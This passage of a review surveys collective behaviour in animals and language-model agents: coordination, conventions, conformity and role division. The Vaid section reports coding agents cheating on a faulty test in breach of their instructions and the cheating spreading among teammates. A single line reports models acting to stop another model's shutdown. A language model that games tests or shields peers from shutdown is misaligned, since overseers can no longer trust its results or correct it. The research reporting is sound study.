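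Petrov and colleagues could not test whether stinging falls at high concentrations, because their calculation assumes that it never does. They point out that the scent around a bee in a group rises gradually, and the bee may sting as soon as the scent reaches its own threshold. The bees tested alone met a high concentration all at once. The fall in stinging may therefore matter little in a real attack, even if the laboratory result is correct.

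### European and African bees

African honeybees defend their nests more fiercely than European ones, sending out more bees and sending them faster. Biologists have suggested that this is because predators attack African bees more often. African bees may also face tougher predators, such as the honey badger.

López-Incera and colleagues simulated colonies of 200 bees, varying how often disturbances were false alarms and how many stings it took to drive a predator away. For the European colonies, 60% of disturbances were false alarms and predators fled after 15 to 25 stings. For the African colonies, 30% were false alarms and predators fled after 15 to 70 stings. After training, the African bees stung more readily at low concentrations of alarm pheromone and kept stinging at much higher ones.

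The researchers then tested both types of colony against two predators, without letting the bees see when a predator was leaving. The African colonies overreacted to the predator that fled after 20 stings and lost more bees than necessary. They survived the one that took 55 stings to drive away, but the European colonies, which had never met such a predator in training, were almost wiped out.

The result at low concentrations matches earlier experiments on Africanized bees, hybrids of African and European bees. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers already knew about the difference between the bees and chose the settings to represent existing explanations for it. They found no field measurements of how often predators attack either type. The prediction for high concentrations is a better test because nobody had yet measured how African or Africanized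 bees respond at those levels.

### Alarm calls that help the caller

An alarm call can save others while drawing a predator's attention to the caller. Nunley (2026), in *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, studied how calls work by evolving pairs of agents that share the same small neural network. The agents move over a patchwork of two types of cover. A predator attacks every 150 time steps, and only one type of cover is safe. Only one agent, the sentinel, receives a warning of which type is safe, but each agent can make an on-off call that both hear.

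Fitness depends on how many of the two agents survive, averaged over 20 trials, with most of the weight on the worst trial. In about 5% of more than 2,000 evolutionary runs, both agents survived every attack. Most of the 112 perfect networks used one of three strategies:

- **Safety calling (39%).** The agent calls once it has reached safe cover.
- **Alarm indication (22%).** The agent calls whenever there is a threat, and can escape without hearing itself.
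- **Self-regulatory calling (20%).** The agent also calls during a threat, but needs to hear its own call to keep escaping.

When Nunley stopped the agents from hearing themselves, average fitness fell from 1 to 0.90 for safety callers, 0.73 for alarm indicators and 0.40 for self-regulatory callers. When the agents could not hear each other, it fell to 0.58 for all three. A self-regulatory caller therefore uses the same call to guide its partner and to control its own behaviour.

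A network with only five neurons can store little information about a recent warning. The agent's own call may serve as an external memory, because at each step it hears its call from the step before. Larger networks might not need this. The percentages also describe only the networks that scored perfectly, so they don't show how common each strategy was among the other 95% of runs.

Calling carries no risk for these agents, since the predator cannot hear them. The agents are also identical copies whose fitness depends on both surviving. The experiment therefore shows that a call can help the caller as well as its partner, but it doesn't explain why an animal would risk its life to warn others.

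### Keeping watch

In Nunley's simulation the program assigns the role of sentinel, whereas animals in nature have to divide up the watching themselves. In some species every animal looks up now and then, an arrangement known as "many eyes". In others, such as meerkats, one animal stands guard while the rest feed, and the guard can seem self-sacrificing.

Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Eyes and Sentinels in Selfish and Cooperative Groups*, give a different explanation. Theirs is a mathematical analysis, not a learning experiment. The fitness of animal i is

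fᵢ = b(S) − c(vᵢ)

where vᵢ is how much it watches and S is the total for the group. The benefit b is the same for everyone, because whoever spots a predator warns the rest, but each animal pays the cost c of its own watching.

Whether animals do better to share the watching or leave it to one depends on how the burden grows with the amount of watching. In an open field, an occasional glance takes almost no time from feeding, but constant watching leaves no time to feed, so the burden rises ever more steeply. Suppose two animals need a total of 2 units of watching, and an animal that does v units bears a burden of v². If they share the work equally, the total burden is 1 + 1 = 2. If one does it all, the burden is 4. Where there is a mound or tree to climb, most of the burden comes from getting there, and watching longer adds little. If the burden is √v, the total is still 2 when they share,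 but only about 1.4 with a single guard.

The same division of work can arise when each animal looks after only itself. An extra moment of watching benefits every animal equally, so the division depends on how much each one loses by it. In the open field, the animal that is already watching more loses more from an extra moment. It cuts back, the other does more, and they end up watching equally. On the mound, the guard loses less from an extra moment than an animal that is still feeding would, so the guard watches more and the other stops altogether. The guard is worse off than the others, but it would be even worse off if it stopped while no other animal was watching.

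The result for selfish guards depends on animals adjusting their behaviour to one another. If each animal instead inherited a fixed amount of watching, a type that never watched could spread among the guards by relying on them. Pilgrim and colleagues argue that flexible behaviour is more realistic, since foraging meerkats watch less when a guard is on duty.

They checked the analysis with simulated groups of 16, in which one animal at a time switched to the level of watching that was best for itself or for the group. The simulations show that a lone guard is not good evidence of self-sacrifice, in animals or in trained agents. They don't show whether agents could learn these levels by trial and error, because the program calculated them directly.

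### Feeding offspring

Giving food away is harder to explain by self-interest, because the giver loses what the other gains. W. D. Hamilton, who also proposed the selfish herd, showed in 1964 how such behaviour can evolve among relatives. A gene for helping spreads if

rb > c

where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. Suppose an animal gives away food and has 0.4 fewer offspring on average as a result, while the recipient has 1 more. If the recipient is its own young, r is 1/2 in a species with two parents. Then rb is 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so the gene spreads. If the recipient is a niece, r is 1/4 and rb is only 0.25, so it does not. The evolution of help directed at relatives is called kin selection.

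*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether altruistic feeding would arise among up to 2,500 agents that evolve without a reward or fitness score. The agents search a grid for plants, each worth 20 units of energy. An agent with at least 85 units can produce a child, which starts next to it with a slightly altered copy of its neural network. An agent can also give 20 units to the agent directly in front of it. It can see which of the agents around it are infants and which are its own children.

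A newborn has 65 units of energy and remains an infant for 100 steps. If it moves or acts at every step without finding food, it runs out of energy after about 59 steps. Because each child has only one parent and inherits nearly the same network, r is close to 1, and feeding should spread whenever b exceeds c. b can exceed c even though feeding only transfers food, because the same meal may save a hungry infant and make little difference to a well-fed adult.

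The researchers made infancy harder by reducing the energy infants got from food, making their attempts to eat fail more often, or making their attempts to move fail more often. They ran each setting 20 times for 500,000 steps. Agents fed one another more in runs where being fed seemed to lengthen an infant's life more. They also favoured their own children more strongly in these runs, even after the researchers allowed for how often parents and children faced each other.

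Then Taylor-Davies and colleagues removed two possible ways for help to reach relatives. In one set of runs, parents could no longer tell their own children from other infants. In another, children were born at random places on the grid. Both changes weakened the pattern, but random birthplaces weakened it much more. When children are born beside their parents, an agent can help its own family just by feeding whichever infant is nearby.

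The experiment supports the general idea behind Hamilton's rule but does not test its exact condition, rb > c. The researchers never measured c, the cost to the parent. They estimated b, the benefit to the infant, by comparing the lifespans of infants that were fed with those of infants that were not. This method probably exaggerates the benefit, because an infant that survives longer for other reasons has more chances to be fed than one that dies after five steps. The estimated benefit also explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much feeding took place.

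### Giving another agent more choice

An agent can also learn to protect another agent that is neither a relative nor part of a group with a shared reward. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to assist another agent, the leader, without knowing its goal. They reasoned that a leader with more options will usually do better, whatever its goal. They therefore based the helper's reward on how many options the leader has, measured, for instance, by the number of different situations the leader could reach within the next few steps.

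For larger worlds, the researchers used a simpler measure based on the leader's next action:

C = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability that the leader takes action a. C is 2 bits if the leader is equally likely to take any of four actions, and close to 0 if it is almost certain to take one of them.

In the first test, a door separated the leader from an apple and stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learned to stand there, provided its reward used a long enough look-ahead. In the second, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor. With a short look-ahead, some helpers blocked the entrance because the leader would have few options inside the corridor. A longer look-ahead solved the problem. The researchers could recognise the failure because they knew about the apple, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows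 the leader's goal. In those cases, it would be hard to tell whether a helper was protecting the leader's freedom or keeping it from its goal.

In the third test, three chasers hunted the leader, and three helpers learned to shield it. The chasers caught the leader less often than when the helpers learned from the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the leader's choice changes at every step, whereas the helpers learn little from a reward for avoiding capture until the leader is caught.

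The test favoured the helpers. The chasers could not see them and had finished learning before the helpers arrived, so they could not learn to go around them. The helpers also risked little, since their only penalty was for leaving the area. The simpler measure is also flawed, because it records how undecided the leader is rather than how good its options are. A surrounded leader might consider every move equally bad, and would then score as highly as one with several safe ways out.

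*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that language models often act to prevent another model from being shut down, but it does not show that they learned to do this in a group.

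## Majority-following among language model agents

The language model agents in the experiments below have fixed weights, so they "learn" only by adapting in context. How far an agent can adapt depends on the text the program gives it, such as a list of other agents' current choices, a record of its own last five games, or a file of its teammates' work.

### Choosing between two meaningless options

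In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether agents would settle on one option when neither was better and nobody had asked them to agree. Their preprint, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025), sets out the procedure:

1. Half of the agents start with option k and half with option z.
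2. The program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the option each one supports. The agent's own option is not on the list.
3. The prompt calls the others "your friends" and asks which option the agent wants to support.
4. The answer replaces the agent's old option, and the program picks another agent.
5. The run ends when everyone agrees, or when each agent has answered about ten times.

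The agents have no memory between steps, not even of the option they last held, so they can't try to stay consistent with it.

Most models slightly prefer one letter to the other. The program therefore swaps the two letters at random between steps, so that a preference for k helps each side equally often. Without the swap, the agents might all choose k because they share a preference for it, even if they weren't responding to one another. The swap did not work for "yes" and "no" because the preference for "yes" was too strong.

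The ten models date from 2023 and 2024. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

To find out why, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the state of the group. Let m again be the average opinion, with the two options counted as +1 and −1. The probability that an agent picks the first option is approximately

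P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent ignores the others and picks at random. In a group split 30 to 20, m is 0.2, and an agent with β = 1 joins the larger side about 60% of the time, much as if it had copied one member at random. At β = 3 it does so 77% of the time.

The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet in which every atom responds to the average direction of all the others. The formula is also the logistic curve, a standard choice for any yes-or-no response that becomes more likely as some quantity grows, so the match with the magnet is less remarkable than it sounds. The formula is useful because it predicts what a whole group will do from a single fitted number.

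To test whether the weak followers were bad at counting, De Marzo and colleagues asked the models for the most frequent letter in a sequence of k's and z's, with each letter making up between 40% and 60% of the sequence. With 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did not follow majorities, was at least as good at finding them. However, the sequences contained no names, so they were easier to read than the lists of friends.

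The majority force depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model. Two of five prompt versions gave a very different curve for Llama 3 70B, and one gave a somewhat different curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### From a majority to unanimity

Each step replaces one agent's opinion, which is m on average, with a new one. The new opinion is +1 with probability P(m) and −1 otherwise, so its average is 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(βm). The group's opinion therefore drifts at a rate of

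tanh(βm) − m

per round, where a round is one update per agent on average. The drift stops at a value m* that satisfies

m* = tanh(βm*)

An even split, m* = 0, always satisfies this equation, but whether it lasts depends on β. If chance gives one side a slight lead, m is small and tanh(βm) is close to βm, so the drift is close to (β − 1)m. The lead shrinks if β is below 1. If β is above 1, the lead grows until m reaches a second solution, which is 0.86 at β = 1.5 (93% on one side) and 0.96 at β = 2 (98%).

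Full agreement takes more than that. In a nearly unanimous group, an agent still picks the minority option with probability 1/(1 + e²ᵝ), or roughly e⁻²ᵝ. A group of N agents therefore contains about Ne⁻²ᵝ dissenters at any time. That number falls to 1 when

β = ½ ln N

which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues reach this threshold by a longer route, asking when ordinary fluctuations around m* are large enough to carry the group to 1.

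The time to reach unanimity grows logarithmically with group size above the second threshold and exponentially below it. With β = 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter on average, so it will soon reach unanimity. A group of 1,000 has about 21, and the chance that all its members agree at a given moment is less than one in a million.

### Group size and Dunbar's number

For most models the majority force weakens as the group grows, while the threshold for unanimity rises. The two meet at a critical group size:

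| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000, possibly more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest group tested |

These are old models. Later work by the same group covers newer ones, including GPT-5 Mini, but concentrates on a different question, described below.

The preprint reports that the critical size grows exponentially with a model's scores on standard tests, while the published abstract describes the growth only as rapid. Some of this growth follows from how the critical size is defined. At the critical size N, the majority force β equals ½ ln N, so N = e²ᵝ, and a steady rise in β produces an exponential rise in N. At their respective critical sizes, GPT-4 Turbo's majority force is only about twice that of Llama 3 70B, but its critical size is more than 30 times as large.

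De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain. They put it at about 200 and conclude that some models can coordinate in larger groups than people do informally.

The comparison with a village of 200 is weak, mainly because each agent sees a complete list of everyone's current opinion, while a villager has to find out what others think by meeting them. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, call agents that see everyone's opinion "globally informed" and treat them as a different case from agents that meet in pairs.

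The two limits also measure different things. Dunbar's number concerns lasting relationships, while these agents have no memory and receive new names as the experiment runs. The agents' limit concerns unanimity, so a group of 1,000 in which 98% agree counts as a failure, although most people would call a village with that much agreement coordinated. The experiment also included no people. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), Öz adds that Dunbar's number is disputed and that people coordinate through language, institutions and shared goals.

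A fair comparison would show people the same list of names and letters and ask them to pick a letter. Given a complete tally, people might agree in groups far larger than 200. The opposite test would show each agent only a few of the others' choices.

### Groups stuck on an option their members disfavour

Most real choices are not between k and z. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave nine models 100 pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and added a bias h to the formula:

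P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A bias of 0.2 has the same effect on an agent as an extra lead of 0.2 for the option it favours. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group picks its favoured option 69% of the time. Yet if the group starts with nearly everyone on the other option, it stays there, with about 94% supporting the option that each of them disfavours. It can escape only if the bias exceeds

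h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This limit is 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3, so stronger followers can get stuck against stronger preferences.

More than 60% of the pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30% for GPT-5 Mini. Test runs that started with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side largely stayed there or recovered as the formula predicted.

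The researchers also added stubborn agents that never change their opinion. In one case, 35 of them pushed a group of 50 Gemma agents to the other side, and the group stayed there after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary shift. The agents remember nothing, but their current opinions still reflect the group's history. Couzin and colleagues' simulated animals showed the same kind of dependence on history when their alignment zones widened and narrowed.

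De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call the stuck groups misaligned, meaning that each has settled on a position that goes against its members' own bias. This is worrying only if the bias favored the better position.

Models also follow majorities that are plainly wrong. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia. It was based on the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. The models were always right when alone, but began to give wrong answers when told that a group had done so. They conformed more to "scientists" and "judges" than to "kids" or "chatbots". In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked a model the same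 question many times, with and without an invented consensus, and found that frontier models still conform.

People may respond to groups differently from language models. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a single ally cut conformity in Asch's experiments from about 32% to 5.5%, so unanimity mattered more than the size of the majority. The curve fitted to the language models shows no such effect. At β = 2, one dissenter among 50 lowers the chance of joining the majority only from 98.2% to 97.9%. But Asch's groups were much smaller and his questions had right answers, so the two results are not directly comparable.

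### Conventions from playing in pairs

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the agents never see the whole group. In each game, the program pairs two of 24 agents at random, and each picks a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent sees a record of its last five games, with both players' choices and its score. Its prompt includes an instruction to maximise its points but does not mention a wider population. The points appear only as text in the prompt and do not change the model's weights.

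Agents are therefore prompted to match a partner, but the whole population's agreement on one letter is emergent. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents agreed within about 15 rounds, and Llama 2 agents took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference. Ashery and colleagues traced this in Llama 3.1 agents that could choose only Q or M. With no games to look back on, an agent picked M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance in 10,000 trials. After a match it nearly always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. The preference appeared in the third game:

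| First game | Second game | Third choice |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | M in 85% of cases |
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | Q in 45% of cases |

The two histories are mirror images, so an agent that treated the letters alike would have the same percentage in both rows. This agent favors M in both. Across all likely histories, it picks M 56% of the time in the third game, and M's lead grows over further games until every agent uses it.

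Ashery and colleagues describe this as collective bias without individual bias. More exactly, the bias is absent from an agent's first choice but present in how a single agent responds to certain histories, so researchers could find it by giving one agent an invented history. Flint and colleagues did essentially this, recording a model's response to each of the 1,365 histories possible with two words and a memory of five games. They then used the stored responses to simulate large populations, and the results closely matched populations of real agents. Testing a single agent can therefore predict what this kind of group will do, but only if the tests cover its responses to histories as well as its first choice.

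Their simulations show that interaction can strengthen a preference, create one or reverse it. Llama 3.1 agents that individually favoured "straight" over "gay" converged on "gay" in groups of six or more. Larger groups were also more predictable. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. Chance early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so even a slight bias prevails. Nearly all the large populations reached agreement, so the size limit that De Marzo and colleagues found does not apply to language model agents in general. These agents had a memory and a stated incentive to match, either of which could explain the difference.

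Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn an established convention by introducing committed agents that always use the other letter. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. The share depended on the model and the letter, since a convention was harder to overturn when it used the letter the agents leaned towards. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned a convention on the letter they favoured less even without any committed agents.

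The 2% figure is one agent in a population of 48. The agents in that population also remembered only three games instead of five, so a few encounters with the newcomer could fill most of their memory. The range is too wide to give a general tipping point for language model agents that can be compared with the human 25%.

### Agents in human groups

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed people with agents based on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can read images. Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds in random pairs. Both partners described the same abstract shape in one sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned money for similar descriptions and did not know how many of their partners were AI.

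| Agents in the group | Average similarity in the last round | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | |
| 3 | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 8 | 0.53 | −23.1% |
| 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 18 | 0.725 | +4% |

In the group with three agents, the agents seemed to move towards the people's way of describing the shape, although with so few agents the difference could be chance. In the groups with eight or more, the people moved more towards the agents than the agents did towards the people. The group with three agents settled on comparing the shape to real things, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 agents listed triangles and squares.

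Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree, a moderate number hinder agreement, and a large number impose their own convention. The participant counts imply that each row of the table describes a single group. Because people in a group influence one another, the study has only one independent result per condition, however small the reported p-values. The drop with eight agents has some further support, because a second group, with eight agents told to adopt their partners' wording, ended with a similar score. A third group, with eight agents based on a smaller model, scored 0.725.

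The dip in the middle may also come partly from the measure, which averages over all pairs of members. If people and agents each settled on their own description, pairs with one person and one agent would have low scores. These mixed pairs make up 23% of all pairs when there are three agents, 46% when there are eight, 52% when there are 12 and 39% when there are 18. The average would therefore fall and recover even if neither side influenced the other. Separate scores for people and agents would show how much of the dip comes from the mixed pairs.

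After the game, people said they were less willing to adopt a description if they thought its writer was an AI. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents and only six people, although people there agreed less with the group's final description.

### How cheating spreads

Following a group matters more when the group is doing something forbidden. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade special code for passing the tests and told agents to stop and report a task they could not complete. Cheating included, for instance, writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

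When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's previous submissions. The program labelled code in this record "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents in these live teams were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. They may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others, which would produce both more cheats to see and more cheating by the agents who saw them. A later experiment avoids this confound by planting cheats in the record. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 44% cheated without a planted cheat and 96% did so when the record contained one accepted cheat. The same change raised GPT-4.1's rate of cheating from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. The effect is still large,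 but for Luna it is smaller than the gap between 4% and 94% in the live teams suggests.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. In networks without warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while other agents cheated 2% of the time. This gap may overstate the influence of neighbours, because warnings in some networks reduced both an agent's own cheating and the number of cheaters around it. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

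Honest agents could reduce cheating. When a record without labels contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and two messages cut it to 2. A warning had much less effect after the program had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated.

### Imitation or inference?

An agent that cheats after seeing a cheat may be imitating it, or it may have inferred from the record that cheating is allowed. Vaid separated the two by changing one part of the record at a time:

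| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 4 of 68 |
| No cheat, but a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 |
| A cheat labelled accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised its author | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 59 of 172 |

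Imitation can't explain the second row, because there was nothing to imitate. Approval alone can't explain the last two rows, since many agents used a method that the record showed had been rejected or punished. Both imitation and approval therefore seem to influence the agents. Agents imitated the general method rather than the text, as every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code.

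"Permission" may not be quite the right word for what Vaid thinks the accepted label conveys. The sentence in the second row describes what it takes to succeed, not what is allowed, and the instructions still forbade cheating. Agents may have inferred that the rule would not be enforced, or that passing mattered more. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The agents that saw the failures had not seen anyone cheat or any approval of cheating, but they could infer that honest code would not pass.

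Vaid also applied a probe to Llama 3.1 8B. The probe is a simple detector trained on the model's internal activity to pick up statements that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is being told that cheating is permitted, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The difference fits the idea of permission, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and a small model that gives single replies may not work like the agents in the main experiments.

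The record influenced the agents mainly while its text remained in the conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty.

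Researchers could further separate the explanations by showing agents an accepted violation of a different rule, which would signal leniency without demonstrating a usable cheat. If cheating on the tests still rose, copying the method could not be the reason. The explanation may also differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials, and each time it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat.

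## Division of roles among language model agents

Following the majority works when agents only need to agree, but it fails when a task requires them to act differently. Two predators, for example, catch more prey when one chases and the other blocks. Taking different roles is particularly hard for language model agents, because copies of one model tend to reach the same conclusion when they read the same prompt.

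### A game that identical agents cannot solve

Riedl studied this with a guessing game that psychologists devised for people. Ten agents each propose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know one another's guesses or the size of the group. After each round, they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

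Someone guessing alone would do well with binary search, which means always guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible. Suppose the target is 75 and all ten agents do this:

| Round | Each agent's guess | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 250 | Too high |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | Too high |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | Too low |
| 4 | 9 | 90 | Too high |
| 5 | 7 | 70 | Too low |
| 6 | 8 | 80 | Too high |

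No whole number lies between 7 and 8, so from here the total can only alternate between 70 and 80. To reach 75, five agents must say 7 and five must say 8, but the feedback gives no agent a reason to pick one over the other. When Riedl simulated agents that follow this search rule exactly, they solved the game only when the target was divisible by the size of the group.

*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Agents that follow the same deterministic policy and start in interchangeable positions stay interchangeable until chance or a difference in what they observe separates them. Until then, no procedure can single one out for a special role.

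A group can reach the target by chance. If each of the ten agents tossed a coin to choose between 7 and 8, the total would be 75 in about one round in four. A target of 71 is harder, because exactly one agent must say 8, which would happen in about one round in 100. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%, while each additional group member reduced them by about 8%. Because a group can solve the game without dividing the work, Riedl also measured how the agents' guesses depended on one another.

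### Three prompts

For the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

- **Plain.** The prompt gives the rules and the agent's past guesses and feedback, and recommends binary search.
- **Persona.** The prompt also describes a character for the agent to play, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- **Persona and others.** The prompt also asks the agent to consider, as a secondary approach, what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to adjust its own guess to complement theirs.

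By pooling many groups, Riedl found synergy, meaning information that agents carry only jointly, with all three prompts. One test measured whether a group's total error predicts its own future better than the members do separately. Only about 3.5% of single groups passed it at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. On a test of pairs of agents, 37% of groups with the plain prompt passed, compared with 44% with the persona prompt and 18% with the third prompt. The ranking of the prompts depends on the comparison, because only the third passed against Riedl's simulated agents.

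The prompts had a clearer effect on whether agents kept distinct habits. Riedl tested whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others or changed their guesses at a different rate. With the plain prompt, such differences came mostly from random variation and drift. Personas made them more common and more stable, and the third prompt made them more common still. In one group with the third prompt, agents that had received identical feedback made different choices in the third round. One stayed at 6, the midpoint, because it expected others to guess on either side, while another guessed 8.

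Only the third prompt produced what Riedl calls goal-directed alignment, measured by how much information three agents' current guesses give about the group's next error. This was close to zero with the first two prompts and clearly positive with the third. A group that strictly alternates between too high and too low would also be predictable, but Riedl removes this effect by subtracting a baseline from data shuffled in two-round blocks, which preserves the alternation. Three agents' guesses gave hardly more information than those of the best pair among them, so the alignment did not depend on complicated three-way arrangements.

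The three prompts did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success by itself, but groups that had both did better (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs members who contribute different things but aim at the same target. This is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign groups to high or low synergy, so something else about those groups may explain their success. Riedl also estimated that the third prompt, by raising synergy, improved success by about 3 percentage points, but this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance.

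The wording of the prompts limits what the experiment shows about emergence. All three recommend binary search, which fails when every agent uses it. The third also explicitly asks for complementary behaviour, so the agents only had to work out who would guess high and who would guess low. Riedl tested the instruction to think about others only in combination with personas, so it is unclear whether the alignment requires both.

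Neither the choice of personas in a group nor their variety had a detectable effect on the group's success. This fits the idea that a persona works mainly as a label that gives otherwise identical agents a basis for acting differently.

### When differing does not help

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, which solved the game at these rates:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
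|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, usually got stuck overshooting in both directions, even though Riedl found significant differences between agents in 80% to 92% of its groups. The figure for Gemini, which succeeded far more often, was 64% to 86%. Differences between agents help only if they offset one another. Three of the four models also did slightly worse with the third prompt than with personas alone, although most of those gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

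Qwen3, which Riedl treats as a reasoning model because it works through a problem at length before answering, failed differently. Its agents often reasoned in circles and never reached a guess. An agent that had learned that 8 was too low and 9 too high would look for a whole number between them and then reread the instructions. Some agents recognised that the others' guesses must have changed, and some noted that the group was oscillating, but they could not decide how to respond. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity".

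To get usable results, Riedl added an instruction telling Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once. The success rates in the table reflect this instruction. It may have helped the agents solve the game as well as stopping their loops of reconsideration, because people also come to solve the game by keeping the same guess while others adjust.

### People playing the same game

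Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, ran the original game with 106 students in 18 groups of 2 to 17. Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds. Students learned the direction of the error in every game and its size in half of them.

In large groups, some members kept adjusting while others changed their guesses little or not at all. Groups whose members differed more in how strongly they reacted finished sooner, although only four groups had ten or more members. In interviews afterwards, many students in the large groups said they had stopped reacting near the target because they expected someone else to make the last correction. In this task, a member who does nothing makes the total easier for the others to steer, even though that member can look like a free-rider.

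Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, gave the same targets and group sizes to groups of older language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows the average number of rounds to a solution, with 15 for unsolved games. The ranges cover different models and prompts:

| Group size | Feedback | People | Language models |
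|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Direction and size | 4.3 | 5.0–11.3 |
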